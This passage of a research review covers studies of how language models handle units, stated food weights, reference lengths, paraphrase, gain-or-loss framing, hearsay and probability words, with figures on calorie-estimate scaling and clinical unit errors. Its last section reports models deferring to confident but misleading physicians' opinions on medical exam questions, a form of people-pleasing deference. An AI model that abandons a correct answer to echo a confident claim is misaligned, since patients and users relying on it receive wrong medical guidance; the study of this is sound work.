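In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models adapt to the person asking. They built conversations in which the user reveals their nationality indirectly, for instance by mentioning the French shop Fnac or a phone number in the French format. The user then asks about a picture, such as a thermometer or a room, and the model must reply with a value and a unit. They scored only the unit. The conversations covered ten countries, and the models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several sizes of Qwen3-VL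 and Gemma 4.

After a single clue, the best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked directly. After two clues, it was almost always right. The choice of unit improved much more slowly. It was correct in 30% to 60% of conversations at the start, since a model can guess a common unit without knowing anything about the user. Even when the country was obvious, models chose the right unit less often than they named the right country, although the prompt asked for an answer that suited the user. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every family except Llama.

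The models could work out that the user was French, and they knew that France uses Celsius, but, much as in the GDP questions, they didn't reliably put the two together. When Miao and colleagues told the models to infer the user's background before answering, the best ones chose the right unit at least as often as they identified the country. Smaller models still fell short.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be reasonable. People playing the chatbot chose the expected unit just over 85% of the time for their own country and a little over 75% of the time for American users. Miao and colleagues also left Britain out of the questions about distance and room size because people there use both metric and imperial units.

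When given no clues, Gemini gave every price in US dollars but most other measurements in metric units. Frequency in web text can easily explain the dollars, since "USD" appeared 113 million times in a large collection of it, about twice as often as all the other tested currencies combined. The metric units are harder to explain this way, because about 70% of the speeds in the same text were in imperial units. A unit's frequency in training text is evidently only part of what makes it the default.

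### Laboratory units

In medicine, models have sometimes varied the unit they answer in when the prompt didn't specify one. In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) sent 726,000 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. They asked for the normal range of common laboratory measurements in a 30-year-old patient and let the model choose the unit. They repeated the same prompts over five days, so the differences show how much answers vary when the wording stays the same.

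For 75 of the measurements, fewer than 80% of the replies wrote the unit the same way. Some differences were only in spelling, such as "liter" and "litre", and others came from using the wrong word, such as "pictogram" for "picogram". Other replies were wrong in substance. One gave the normal haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, as 0.36% to 0.45%. The correct range is 0.36 to 0.45 as a fraction, or 36% to 45%.

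Meyer and colleagues excluded the 75 measurements and analysed 47 others. The upper limits for those 47 still varied, with a median standard deviation of about 16% of the mean. The variation was nearly four times as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Laboratories in different countries report the same test in different units, and mixing them up can be dangerous. A normal blood glucose of 90 mg/dL on an American report would be written as 5.0 mmol/L in much of the rest of the world. A glucose of 5 mg/dL would be a medical emergency. Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a model the same patient's results once in mg/dL and once in mmol/L. The closest studies cover unit conversions within clinical calculations.

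Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, tested models on 940 such calculations. In one error they describe, a model enters a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L (about 1.5 mg/dL) into a formula as 134 mg/dL. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, made 204 unit-conversion errors when it reasoned step by step, according to a second language model that graded the answers. Letting it run code cut its arithmetic errors from 426 to 91 but its unit errors only to 181. Giving it the correct formula, without code, cut the unit errors to 107. Code does the arithmetic correctly but doesn't detect that a number needs converting, whereas a formula can include the units required for each input.

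Supplying the conversion factor can help in the same way. In *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026) asked models to convert doses of one opioid into equivalent doses of another. The conversion ratios come from clinical evidence rather than unit definitions, but the model still has to recall a factor and apply it. For a given pair of drugs, each model tended to repeat a similar wrong ratio, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake. Adding reference ratios to the prompt made the answers much more accurate.

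Models also apply conversions inconsistently. In *A Multimodal, Electrocardiography-Centric Clinical Data Platform With Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Querying*, a model searched a database of heart recordings that stored durations in seconds. When a user asked for durations between 60 and 100 milliseconds, the model searched for 60 to 100 seconds and found nothing, although it converted correctly in other searches of the same database. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which open models sometimes invented conversions for values they should have used as given. It also names mmol/L in place of mg/dL as a risk but does not test it.

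Leaving out the unit also causes errors. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on patients' vital signs. When the models had to count the readings that met some condition, abbreviations and missing units were the main causes of error, while changing the punctuation made almost no difference. The models were more reliable with "blood pressure 120/70 mmHg" than with "BP 120/70", even though the shorter form is clear to a doctor.

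## Whether estimates follow the stated amount

A model can read an amount correctly, need no unit conversion, and still give an estimate that doesn't follow the amount. Food logging is a good place to test for this. People type entries such as "180 g of rice", "a cup of rice" or "two slices of toast", and an app turns the text into calories or grams of carbohydrate. Someone with diabetes may then use the carbohydrate figure to choose an insulin dose.

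When the user states a weight, the correct answer is proportional to it. For example, 360 g of rice has twice as much energy as 180 g, regardless of how much energy each gram contains. A test can therefore check whether a model scales its answers correctly even if the model is wrong about the energy content of rice.

### Elasticity

Elasticity is the proportional change in an estimate per proportional change in the stated amount. If it is constant, the estimate for a given food follows

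estimate = c × weight^β

where β is the elasticity and c is a constant for that food. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the weight doubles the estimate, and at 0 the weight makes no difference. At 0.7, doubling the weight multiplies the estimate by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, so the estimate rises by 62% when it should rise by 100%.

The shortfall grows as the portion moves away from the one the model gets right. Suppose a food has 1 kilocalorie per gram, and a model with an elasticity of 0.7 is correct about 100 g of it:

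| Stated weight | Correct energy | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 g | 25 kcal | 38 kcal | 52% too high |
| 100 g | 100 kcal | 100 kcal | none |
| 200 g | 200 kcal | 162 kcal | 19% too low |
| 400 g | 400 kcal | 264 kcal | 34% too low |

Elasticity measures only how estimates scale with the stated amount. A model whose estimates were always twice the true energy would have an elasticity of 1, even though every estimate would be wrong.

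### Seven models at nine weights

Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, measured the elasticity of seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 168 foods at random from a US Department of Agriculture database, 24 from each of seven groups such as fruit, snacks and mixed dishes. The database gives each food a default weight, used when someone in a diet survey doesn't say how much they ate. They asked about every food at nine weights, from a quarter of the default to four times it. Their prompt told the model it was the nutrition estimator in a food-logging app and asked for the weight and energy in a structured format.

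After a trial run on 56 other foods, they fixed the prompts, analysis and success criteria before collecting the main results, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They also averaged three answers to each prompt. Random variation between runs would push estimates both up and down, so it can't easily explain estimates that are consistently too high for small portions and too low for large ones.

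| Model | Elasticity | Average error at a quarter of the default weight | At the default weight | At four times the default weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.979 | −5% | −4% | −9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.978 | +1% | −4% | −5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.954 | +14% | +5% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.709 | +47% | +2% | −33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.694 | +68% | +4% | −23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.692 | +83% | +10% | −20% |
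| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.548 | +130% | +3% | −34% |

All seven elasticities were below 1 by a statistically significant margin, although three were close enough that few users would notice. For the other four, the typical error was 18 to 45 kilocalories on the smallest portions and 135 to 193 on the largest. Mixed dishes and vegetables had the lowest elasticities. The researchers ran versions of the models that store each parameter with reduced precision, but this didn't cause the low elasticities. The three models they rechecked at full precision still had elasticities of 0.47, 0.71 and 0.76.

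The range of weights covers 77% of the other portion sizes that the database lists for these foods, so most of the questions were about ordinary amounts. But a model might treat the heaviest portions as typing mistakes.

### Between the weight and the energy

The models didn't misread the weight. The answer format required them to restate it, and GPT-OSS-20B was within 2% in 94.6% of its answers. Each of the other six models was that close in at least 98.6%.

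The models also knew each food's energy density (energy per 100 g) reasonably well. When Riccio and colleagues asked for it in a separate prompt, the typical error was between 9% and 21%, depending on the model. Poor knowledge of food doesn't explain the low elasticities, because Mistral, Phi-4 and the larger Llama were slightly better at this than Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, whose estimates scaled almost perfectly with the stated amount. Such knowledge seems common. In *Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine general-purpose models about 299 Chinese foods and found excellent agreement with the standard Chinese food table on energy per 100 g.

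Adding the correct density to the prompt raised the elasticity of Mistral, Phi-4 and the larger Llama from about 0.7 to at least 0.97, so these models can evidently do the multiplication. The smaller Llama reached only 0.78, and its answers became much less accurate. 23% of them were right, and another 28% gave the figure for 100 g as if it were for the stated weight.

Riccio and colleagues' analysis of the models' probabilities suggests that the models partly use their own knowledge of density, although the researchers conclude that the models leave it unused. For each food, the researchers took the energy the model gave when the prompt stated no weight, and the energy obtained by multiplying the model's own density figure by the stated weight. They examined how likely the model was to write each possible number. A model that sometimes recalled a usual serving and sometimes calculated would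 have put its probability near both values. The four models with low elasticity mostly put it around a single value in between. On a fitted scale from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure calculation, these four scored between 0.44 and 0.80.

This describes the models' answers, not the computation that produces them. Averaging repeated replies won't remove the shift, because they all come from the same shifted range. The width of that range was also a poor guide to whether the answer was wrong.

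People make a similar error when they recall what they ate, over-reporting small intakes and under-reporting large ones. Models also do this when they estimate meals from photographs. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, small, medium and large meals weighed 408, 581 and 798 g on average, and ChatGPT's estimates averaged 430, 426 and 530 g. *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* reports the same tendency for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outside nutrition, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities, and every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

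Some of this may be sensible. Someone who can't judge a meal's weight from a photograph, or who barely knows a quantity, should lean towards a typical value. But there is no such doubt when a prompt gives the weight as "25 g".

### Multiplying outside the model

Riccio and colleagues recommend asking the model only for the energy density and using code to multiply it by the weight. For 400 g of cooked rice, the model might answer 130 kilocalories per 100 g, and the code would return 130 × 400 / 100 = 520 kilocalories. The prompt doesn't mention the weight, so the weight can't influence the model's answer. The estimate is therefore exactly proportional to the weight, and any mistake in the density causes the same percentage error at every weight.

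For the four models with low elasticity, direct answers at the smallest and largest weights were typically off by a factor of 1.47 to 2.43. The two-step method reduced the error to a factor of 1.20 to 1.38. For six of the seven models, the two-step method was at least as accurate as direct answers at the default weight.

Qwen3.5 was the exception. Its density figures were typically about 9% too low, and its direct answers were more accurate than its two-step estimates at every weight tested. The two-step method might also do worse for foods missing from public nutrition tables, since the models may have learned their density figures from those tables. It also needs a weight to multiply by, which a description like "a bowl of pasta" doesn't provide.

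Food-logging apps with a nutrition database already work this way. Gouda, Sala-Climent and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *FoodScribe*. A language model turns the description into a list of foods with weights in grams, and other software finds each food in the US database and scales its nutrients to match the weight. They also tried having the model supply the database's identification numbers, but it sometimes gave numbers that don't exist.

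One of the three researchers behind the two-step method owns a company whose food-logging app uses language models. The company did not fund or take part in the study, which tested no commercial product.

### A plain question and step-by-step reasoning

The food-logging prompt may have made the models look better than they would in other settings. Riccio and colleagues also removed it and asked only how many kilocalories were in a given weight of the food, telling the models to reply with just the number. Elasticity fell in five of the seven models. Qwen3.5's fell from 0.98 to 0.70. Phi-4's fell from 0.69 to 0.29, so doubling the weight raised its estimate by only about 23%. GPT-OSS-20B, the only model that reasoned before answering, stayed at 0.98.

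The study doesn't show which part of the food-logging prompt helped. The structured format may have helped because it made the models write down the weight as well as the energy, while the plain question allowed only a single number.

The researchers then told the four weaker models to think step by step. The models wrote out an energy density in about 96% to 98% of their answers, and their elasticities rose from 0.29–0.73 to 0.92–1.04, though the smaller Llama's was still clearly below 1. Written steps helped for the same reason that they helped with currency conversions. The answers were still less accurate than the two-step estimates, and were typically off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 at the smallest and largest weights.

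Someone chatting with a current model would rarely ask for only a number, and the model would often work through the steps unprompted. The failure is more likely in apps that request short, structured replies to save time and money. Many of these apps use hosted commercial models, which the study didn't test, so it is unclear how often their users get distorted estimates.

### Why one portion per food hides the failure

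Most nutrition tests include each meal once, at a plausible amount. At the default weight, the smaller Llama's estimates were 3% too high on average, slightly better than Gemma 4's 5%. Testing only at that weight would not show that one model overestimates small portions by 130% and the other by 14%.

The test has to vary the weight while the food stays the same. If it uses a different portion for each food and a model gives too little energy for 400 g of lasagne, the model may have scaled badly or may have the wrong figure for lasagne.

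*NutriBench* (Hua, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this one-portion type. Its 2025 version has 11,857 meal descriptions from 11 countries. A carbohydrate estimate counts as correct if it is within 7.5 g of the true value. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored highest of the 12 models, at 66.8%. All the models date from 2024, so these scores are out of date.

GPT-4o's larger errors on meals with more carbohydrate don't by themselves show that its estimates failed to scale with the amount of carbohydrate. A model that was always 10% too high would show the same trend, with an error of 2 g on a 20 g meal and 10 g on a 100 g meal.

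Newer tests of commercial models have the same limitation. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, described 124 meals with exact weights, such as 80 g of whole wheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil. ChatGPT-5 came within 10 g of the clinicians' figure on 98% of the meals and Claude 4 Sonnet on 89%. Claude missed by more than 10 g on almost half of the meals with more than 50 g of carbohydrate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 did so on 29% of them, mostly by guessing too low. A low elasticity would produce underestimates of large meals, but because each meal was tested at only one amount, the underestimates could equally come from wrong figures for those foods.

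Errors like these matter when people use estimates to set insulin doses. For a patient who takes one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, an error of 10 g changes the dose by one unit. Riccio and colleagues measured only energy, but estimating carbohydrate involves the same multiplication. If carbohydrate estimates behave the same way, someone eating a small snack would take too much insulin and risk dangerously low blood sugar, while someone eating a large meal would take too little.

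### Grams and household measures

Many people don't weigh their food. If they write "a cup of rice", the model must also work out how much the rice weighs, and the weight of a cup depends on the food. A cup of rice is much heavier than a cup of spinach. The American part of the benchmark by Hua and colleagues describes 5,532 meals in both grams and household measures, so the two can be compared.

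The paper contradicts itself on whether most models do better with household measures. A section heading and a figure caption say they do, but a sentence in the text says the reverse. No table gives each model's score for the two kinds of description. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have seen nutrition figures for metric servings in training. This explanation would make more sense if those two models were exceptions and most others did better with household measures, but that is only an inference.

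Only one table separates meals described in grams from those described in household measures. It covers a sample of 72 meals, which the researchers used to compare models with nutritionists. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o was right on 63% of the meals in grams and 58% of those in household measures, a gap of about two meals in this small sample. The appendix also reports a rewording test, which varied the instructions but not the units. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed between 50.8% and 52.7% across four versions of the instructions.

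Looking up nutrition facts had a clearer effect. Facts retrieved from a database improved the Llama 3.1 models' estimates for meals described in grams. For meals described in household measures, the models did better with step-by-step reasoning alone than with reasoning and retrieved facts together. Hua and colleagues think this is because the database mostly lists values per 100 g, which don't apply directly to a cup or a slice. Only one nutritionist was tested with lookups, but the results fit the same pattern. That nutritionist scored 74% on meals in grams and 44% on household measures, while nutritionists without lookups scored 39% and 45%.

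Gouda and colleagues tested newer models on descriptions from the same benchmark and also report better results for metric descriptions. With GPT-5-mini, the average error was 52 kilocalories for meals with metric descriptions and 70 for American meals overall. But their examples are "coffee with a teaspoon of sugar" and "coffee with sugar", so the improvement may come from stating an amount at all. It remains unclear whether grams or cups give better estimates.

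### Reference lengths in videos

Vision-language models, which accept images or video, have a similar problem with lengths. A video alone doesn't show how big anything is, so a question about a ball's speed has to include a reference length, such as the ball's diameter. Multiplying that diameter and any other stated distances by 20 also multiplies the correct speed by 20, because the same video now shows a larger scene.

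Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, multiplied the reference lengths by factors from 0.01 to 100 across 159 questions and measured what amounts to elasticity in eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models' median elasticities ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. At an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold change in the reference length changes the answer only fivefold.

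The models were instructed to trust the reference even when it differed from typical sizes, so they were meant to accept a billiard ball more than a metre wide, however implausible that might seem. Their estimates still seem to have been biased towards the usual sizes of things they recognised, since the median elasticity was 0.42 for internet footage and 0.93 for clips with the background removed.

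Changing only the unit, such as writing 10 mm instead of 1 cm, keeps the size the same, so it doesn't make any object implausible. Tan and colleagues rewrote references this way and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. Depending on the model and the new unit, only 13% to 30% of answers stayed the same, and 40% to 58% changed by more than a factor of two.

This comparison has no repeat baseline, so some answers might have changed anyway. The scoring also seems to have used only the number in each reply, so if a model switched to millimetres, a correct answer would look ten times too large. But that can't be the main explanation, because the median change was a factor of about 1.5 to 2.7.

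The two-step remedy for food doesn't carry over easily to video. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the ratio between the answer and the reference and did the multiplication themselves, its accuracy score fell from 27 to 14. The reference was still in the prompt, and the model's answer changed with it, even though the ratio depends only on the video.

The researchers' training method, equivariance self-distillation, worked better. It starts with the model's own answer to the original question, say 38.4 cm per second, then multiplies every length in the question by 20 and trains the model to answer 768 cm per second. It needs no correct answers, even to start with, because it only teaches the model how its answer should change.

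Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 338 questions about simulated videos. The training took 32 minutes on a laptop. The model's median elasticity rose from 0.66 to 0.94 on new simulated scenes. It rose from 0.33 to 0.57 on the original 159 questions, whose videos show cars, people and other things absent from the training videos. The average accuracy score on those questions, across all the scales, rose from 17.1 to 23.4, which is nearly as high as the 23.9 from training on exact answers. The researchers tried the method on only this small model.

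They also trained a copy on exact answers without changing the lengths in the questions. On the new simulated scenes at their true scale, its accuracy score rose from 28 to 37, but its elasticity fell from 0.66 to 0.18. A benchmark that used only the true sizes would have shown an improvement, even though the model had almost stopped using the reference.

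## Rewording and framing the same question

The tests so far changed a unit or an amount, but most of the variation between real prompts is in the words.

A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in different words and keeps the same emphasis. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have no words in common. A small edit, however, can reverse the meaning, as deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" does.

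Framing means choosing words that stress one side of the same facts. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The statements are equivalent, but the second draws attention to the deaths. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people's decisions can depend on framing, so it might well affect the answers of a model trained on human writing too.

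### Why wording might change an answer

One possible reason is that some phrasings are more common in training text. "What is the capital of Australia?" probably appears far more often than "Which city is Australia's seat of government?", so a model may be more likely to continue the first one with "Canberra". Even a paraphrase with exactly the same meaning could therefore change the answer.

A question can also contain a presupposition, or built-in assumption. "Why can astronauts see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" presupposes that they can, which is false. Text that follows a "why" question usually gives an explanation, so a model may explain the supposed fact instead of correcting it. "Can astronauts see the Great Wall from the Moon?" doesn't presuppose that they can.

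Finally, wording can prompt a model to agree. Someone who writes "This is just a virus, isn't it?" shows which answer they expect. If a model's training rewarded answers that people liked, the model may have learned to give the expected answer.

### Paraphrased instructions

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*. They took the instructions for 120 tasks, such as summarising a text or naming the emotion in a tweet, and had a model rewrite each one in 26 ways. Some rewrites changed the vocabulary, some the sentence structure (syntax), and some the form of a word or a verb such as "should" (morphology). The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters, all now old.

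Most changes had little effect. The median gain was 1.26% for vocabulary changes and 1.19% for syntax changes. Across all types, the median gain was 1.16% and the median loss was 0.87%. The prompts also included several worked examples of the task, so the exact instruction may have mattered less than it would in an ordinary chat.

Some combinations of model and task changed much more. Changes in morphology improved the summaries of Command R+, the largest model, by 23.6%, but made the two smallest models' summaries about 16% worse. No type of paraphrase helped consistently across tasks.

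It is hard to say which linguistic changes matter most. The paper's abstract highlights morphology and vocabulary, but in its results, vocabulary and syntax rank highest, with almost no difference between them. The model that wrote the paraphrases also sometimes made a different type of change from the one requested.

Some of the rewrites also added information. One successful rewrite replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral", which lists the allowed answers. A model that replied "happy" to the old version might have understood the text and still been marked wrong.

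Wahle and colleagues also looked at whether familiar phrasing helped. They searched a 350-billion-token collection of web text for the closest match to each prompt and found that most successful paraphrases were no closer to the web text than the originals. This is only weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help, because a single closest match doesn't show how common a phrasing is. Prompt length also made almost no difference.

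The largest gain the researchers report may be partly due to chance. Choosing the best prompt for every task would raise the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 21.1%, enough to overtake the 70-billion-parameter version. But the best of 26 rewrites will usually beat the original even if the differences between them are random. The researchers tested one model at different temperatures on two types of task and concluded that they couldn't fully rule out randomness as a cause of some gains.

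### Asking for the same number in different ways

Lehmann and colleagues used simpler questions, which makes it easier to be sure that the meaning stayed the same. They asked ten open models for figures such as the length of a river, wording each question three ways, including "How many kilometers long is the river?" and "What is its length in km?" The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences in their answers.

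The researchers measured the spread of the three answers with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 have a coefficient of about 0.41. Smaller models generally had a larger spread.

Part of this spread comes from missing answers. If a model gave a number for only some versions, the researchers counted each missing answer as zero. Two answers of 1,000 and one missing answer therefore have a coefficient of 0.71, much higher than answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. This matters most for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which failed to give a usable number 11% of the time on average, and almost half the time on one of the ten subjects.

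Lehmann and colleagues also asked the models which of two things was larger, and then which was smaller. The models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller one, as Sasaki and colleagues also found for quantities with units. The gap shrank as models got bigger and was negligible for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. It may exist because people write about the larger of two things more often, which would make that question more familiar to the models.

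When the direction of the question stayed the same, the three versions usually produced the same choice. But this was an easy test for some subjects. All three versions of the buildings question asked "Which building is taller?" and differed only in how they worded the instruction to reply with nothing but a name.

### Checked paraphrases and newer models

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases on newer models. Their prompts describe a person or animal in little danger next to an object that is about to be damaged. In one, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are out in steady rain, and the model must say which it would move under cover first.

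The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite 285 of these prompts while keeping every fact and the order of the two options. Two other models then checked each rewrite, and the researchers dropped any that either model rejected. The researchers also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. The table shows how often four models put the person or animal first on the remaining 262 prompts.

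| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable. For the first three models, this suggests that any average effect of these paraphrases was modest. For Jev, which returns a structured choice instead of text, the interval is so wide that we can conclude very little from the test.

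These are also averages, so individual answers may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. About 14% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed when Yang and colleagues paraphrased a sentence. Li and colleagues warn that their result doesn't rule out an effect of arbitrary rewording.

Another of their experiments tested the effects of wording and content separately. The models often stated a rule in their written reasoning, such as "living beings come before property". When the researchers replaced this rule with a neutral sentence of the same length, three Qwen models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Paraphrasing the rule did not produce the same drop.

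### Gains and losses

Framing has a much clearer effect. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health care, finance, education and careers, and legal problems. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, while the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not.

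The researchers set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Adding a neutral version brought the total to 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

| Model | Recommendation differed between gain and loss versions | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
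| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Overall, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, or about 27% without GPT-4o-mini. Complete reversals were rare, at 0.63%. The loss wording usually made the advice one step more negative. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

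The loss wording also raised the risk rating by 0.29 points on average. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, but only 0.11 when it was 80%. Three people also rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced each reply. They judged that replies to the loss wording presented the action as riskier, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, and gave more direct guidance.

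Unlike many studies of wording, this study also measured how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated. The researchers gave three of the models more conversational versions of 32 scenarios and ran each prompt three times. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, even at a temperature of zero, while a gain version and a loss version disagreed 34.3% of the time, so the framing added about 27 percentage points. In Yun and colleagues' study, asking about treatments in positive or negative terms added only about four points. Those prompts included summaries of clinical trials, which may have reduced the effect of the wording.

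The effect of framing also persisted after paraphrasing. In matched runs, gain and loss versions led to different answers 36.8% of the time with the original sentences and 34.2% with the conversational ones.

It is less clear how many of these changes are errors. The startup prompt doesn't say how much the investor could win or lose, so "uncertain" is a reasonable answer, and a small change in wording can switch a model's answer if it was already close to the line between "uncertain" and "no". Someone who writes about the chance of failure may be more worried than someone who writes about the chance of success. That could justify a more cautious tone, but it doesn't change whether the investment is a good idea.

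Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the effect by stating both probabilities in every prompt. In the 60% example, the sentence gives a 60% probability that a positive outcome will happen and a 40% probability that it won't. Disagreement fell to 6.7%, about the same as between repeated runs.

But that is almost guaranteed, because the rewrite turns the gain and loss versions into the same prompt. The result doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. The rewrite is still useful for an app that can find the probability in a user's message and reword it before the model sees it. However, the new sentence always puts the good outcome first, which might make all the advice slightly more positive.

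The researchers also left the two versions different and told the models to base their advice on the probabilities, not on how the prompt phrased them. Disagreement fell only to 22.8%, and most of the framing effect remained. This test is the better guide to what the models can do on their own.

### Facts and hearsay

Some changes to a prompt look like rewording but alter the evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) describes someone who sees wet ground and people with umbrellas and concludes that it has rained. They then hear about a water-splashing festival nearby, which makes rain less likely.

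Jhang asked models for the probability of a conclusion before and after giving them a new piece of information. One version introduced the information with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that". The main tests covered 15 combinations of model and setup, with models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the results are more current than most in this field.

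The new information moved the probabilities in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of the 15 combinations, hearsay moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less than a stated fact did. GPT-OSS-120B and a small Qwen3.5 model showed no reliable difference.

This change of wording doesn't preserve meaning, because a person who reports a festival may be wrong. If q is the probability of a festival after hearing the rumour, then

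P(rain) = q × P(rain if there is a festival) + (1 − q) × P(rain if there is not)

Suppose rain seems 80% likely at first, a festival seems 10% likely, and knowing that the festival will happen would lower the chance of rain to 50%. The chance of rain without a festival must then be about 83%. If a rumour raises the chance of a festival to 70%, the chance of rain becomes 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 83%, or about 60%. The rumour should therefore lower the chance of rain by 20 points, compared with 30 if the festival were certain.

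A smaller response to hearsay is therefore sensible, although nobody has established how much smaller it should be for these questions. Movement in the wrong direction is harder to defend, because the rumour should make rain less likely as long as it makes a festival more likely. Yet Jhang found that hearsay made the probability move the wrong way more often in seven of the combinations. Some of this may be noise, since random variation can reverse a small change more easily than a large one.

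### Words for probabilities

People often write "unlikely" or "possible" instead of a percentage. This preserves the meaning only if the writer and the reader attach the same number to the word.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 such expressions a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost the same numbers as people did.

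The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average is a little misleading because some people give the word a number near zero and others a number near 50. The models' answers are close to those of the second group.

Models also gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. The difference seemed to be about two points larger for negative words, such as "unlikely", than for positive ones. The evidence for this was borderline, and the gap between negative and positive words wasn't statistically significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

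The probabilities that models assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, and those that people assign add up to about 85%. They would add up to 100% if the words were exact opposites. Rewording "likely to succeed" as "unlikely to fail" therefore raises the implied chance of success, by about 4 percentage points for models and 15 for people.

The models saw each expression on its own, so these figures may differ when the expression is part of a sentence. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the models rated as true.

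### Confident and hedged claims

How a prompt reports someone's opinion can also affect the answer. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, added misleading opinions to medical exam questions. In the confident version, other physicians had ruled out the correct answer, while in the hedged version they thought it might not be right. The researchers also varied whether the physicians were experienced.

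The eight models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which is current. Confident claims caused more errors than hedged ones, and confidence mattered more than the physicians' experience or whether the prompt called the model an assistant or an expert. GPT-4o was the most easily misled. The small open models were less affected, and the misleading opinion occasionally raised their scores.

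Lim and colleagues suggest that the commercial models had more training to please users and so deferred more readily. But the prompts presented the claims as other physicians' opinions, not the user's own, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether models agree with the person they are talking to. The stronger models may also have deferred more because they made more use of everything in the prompt.

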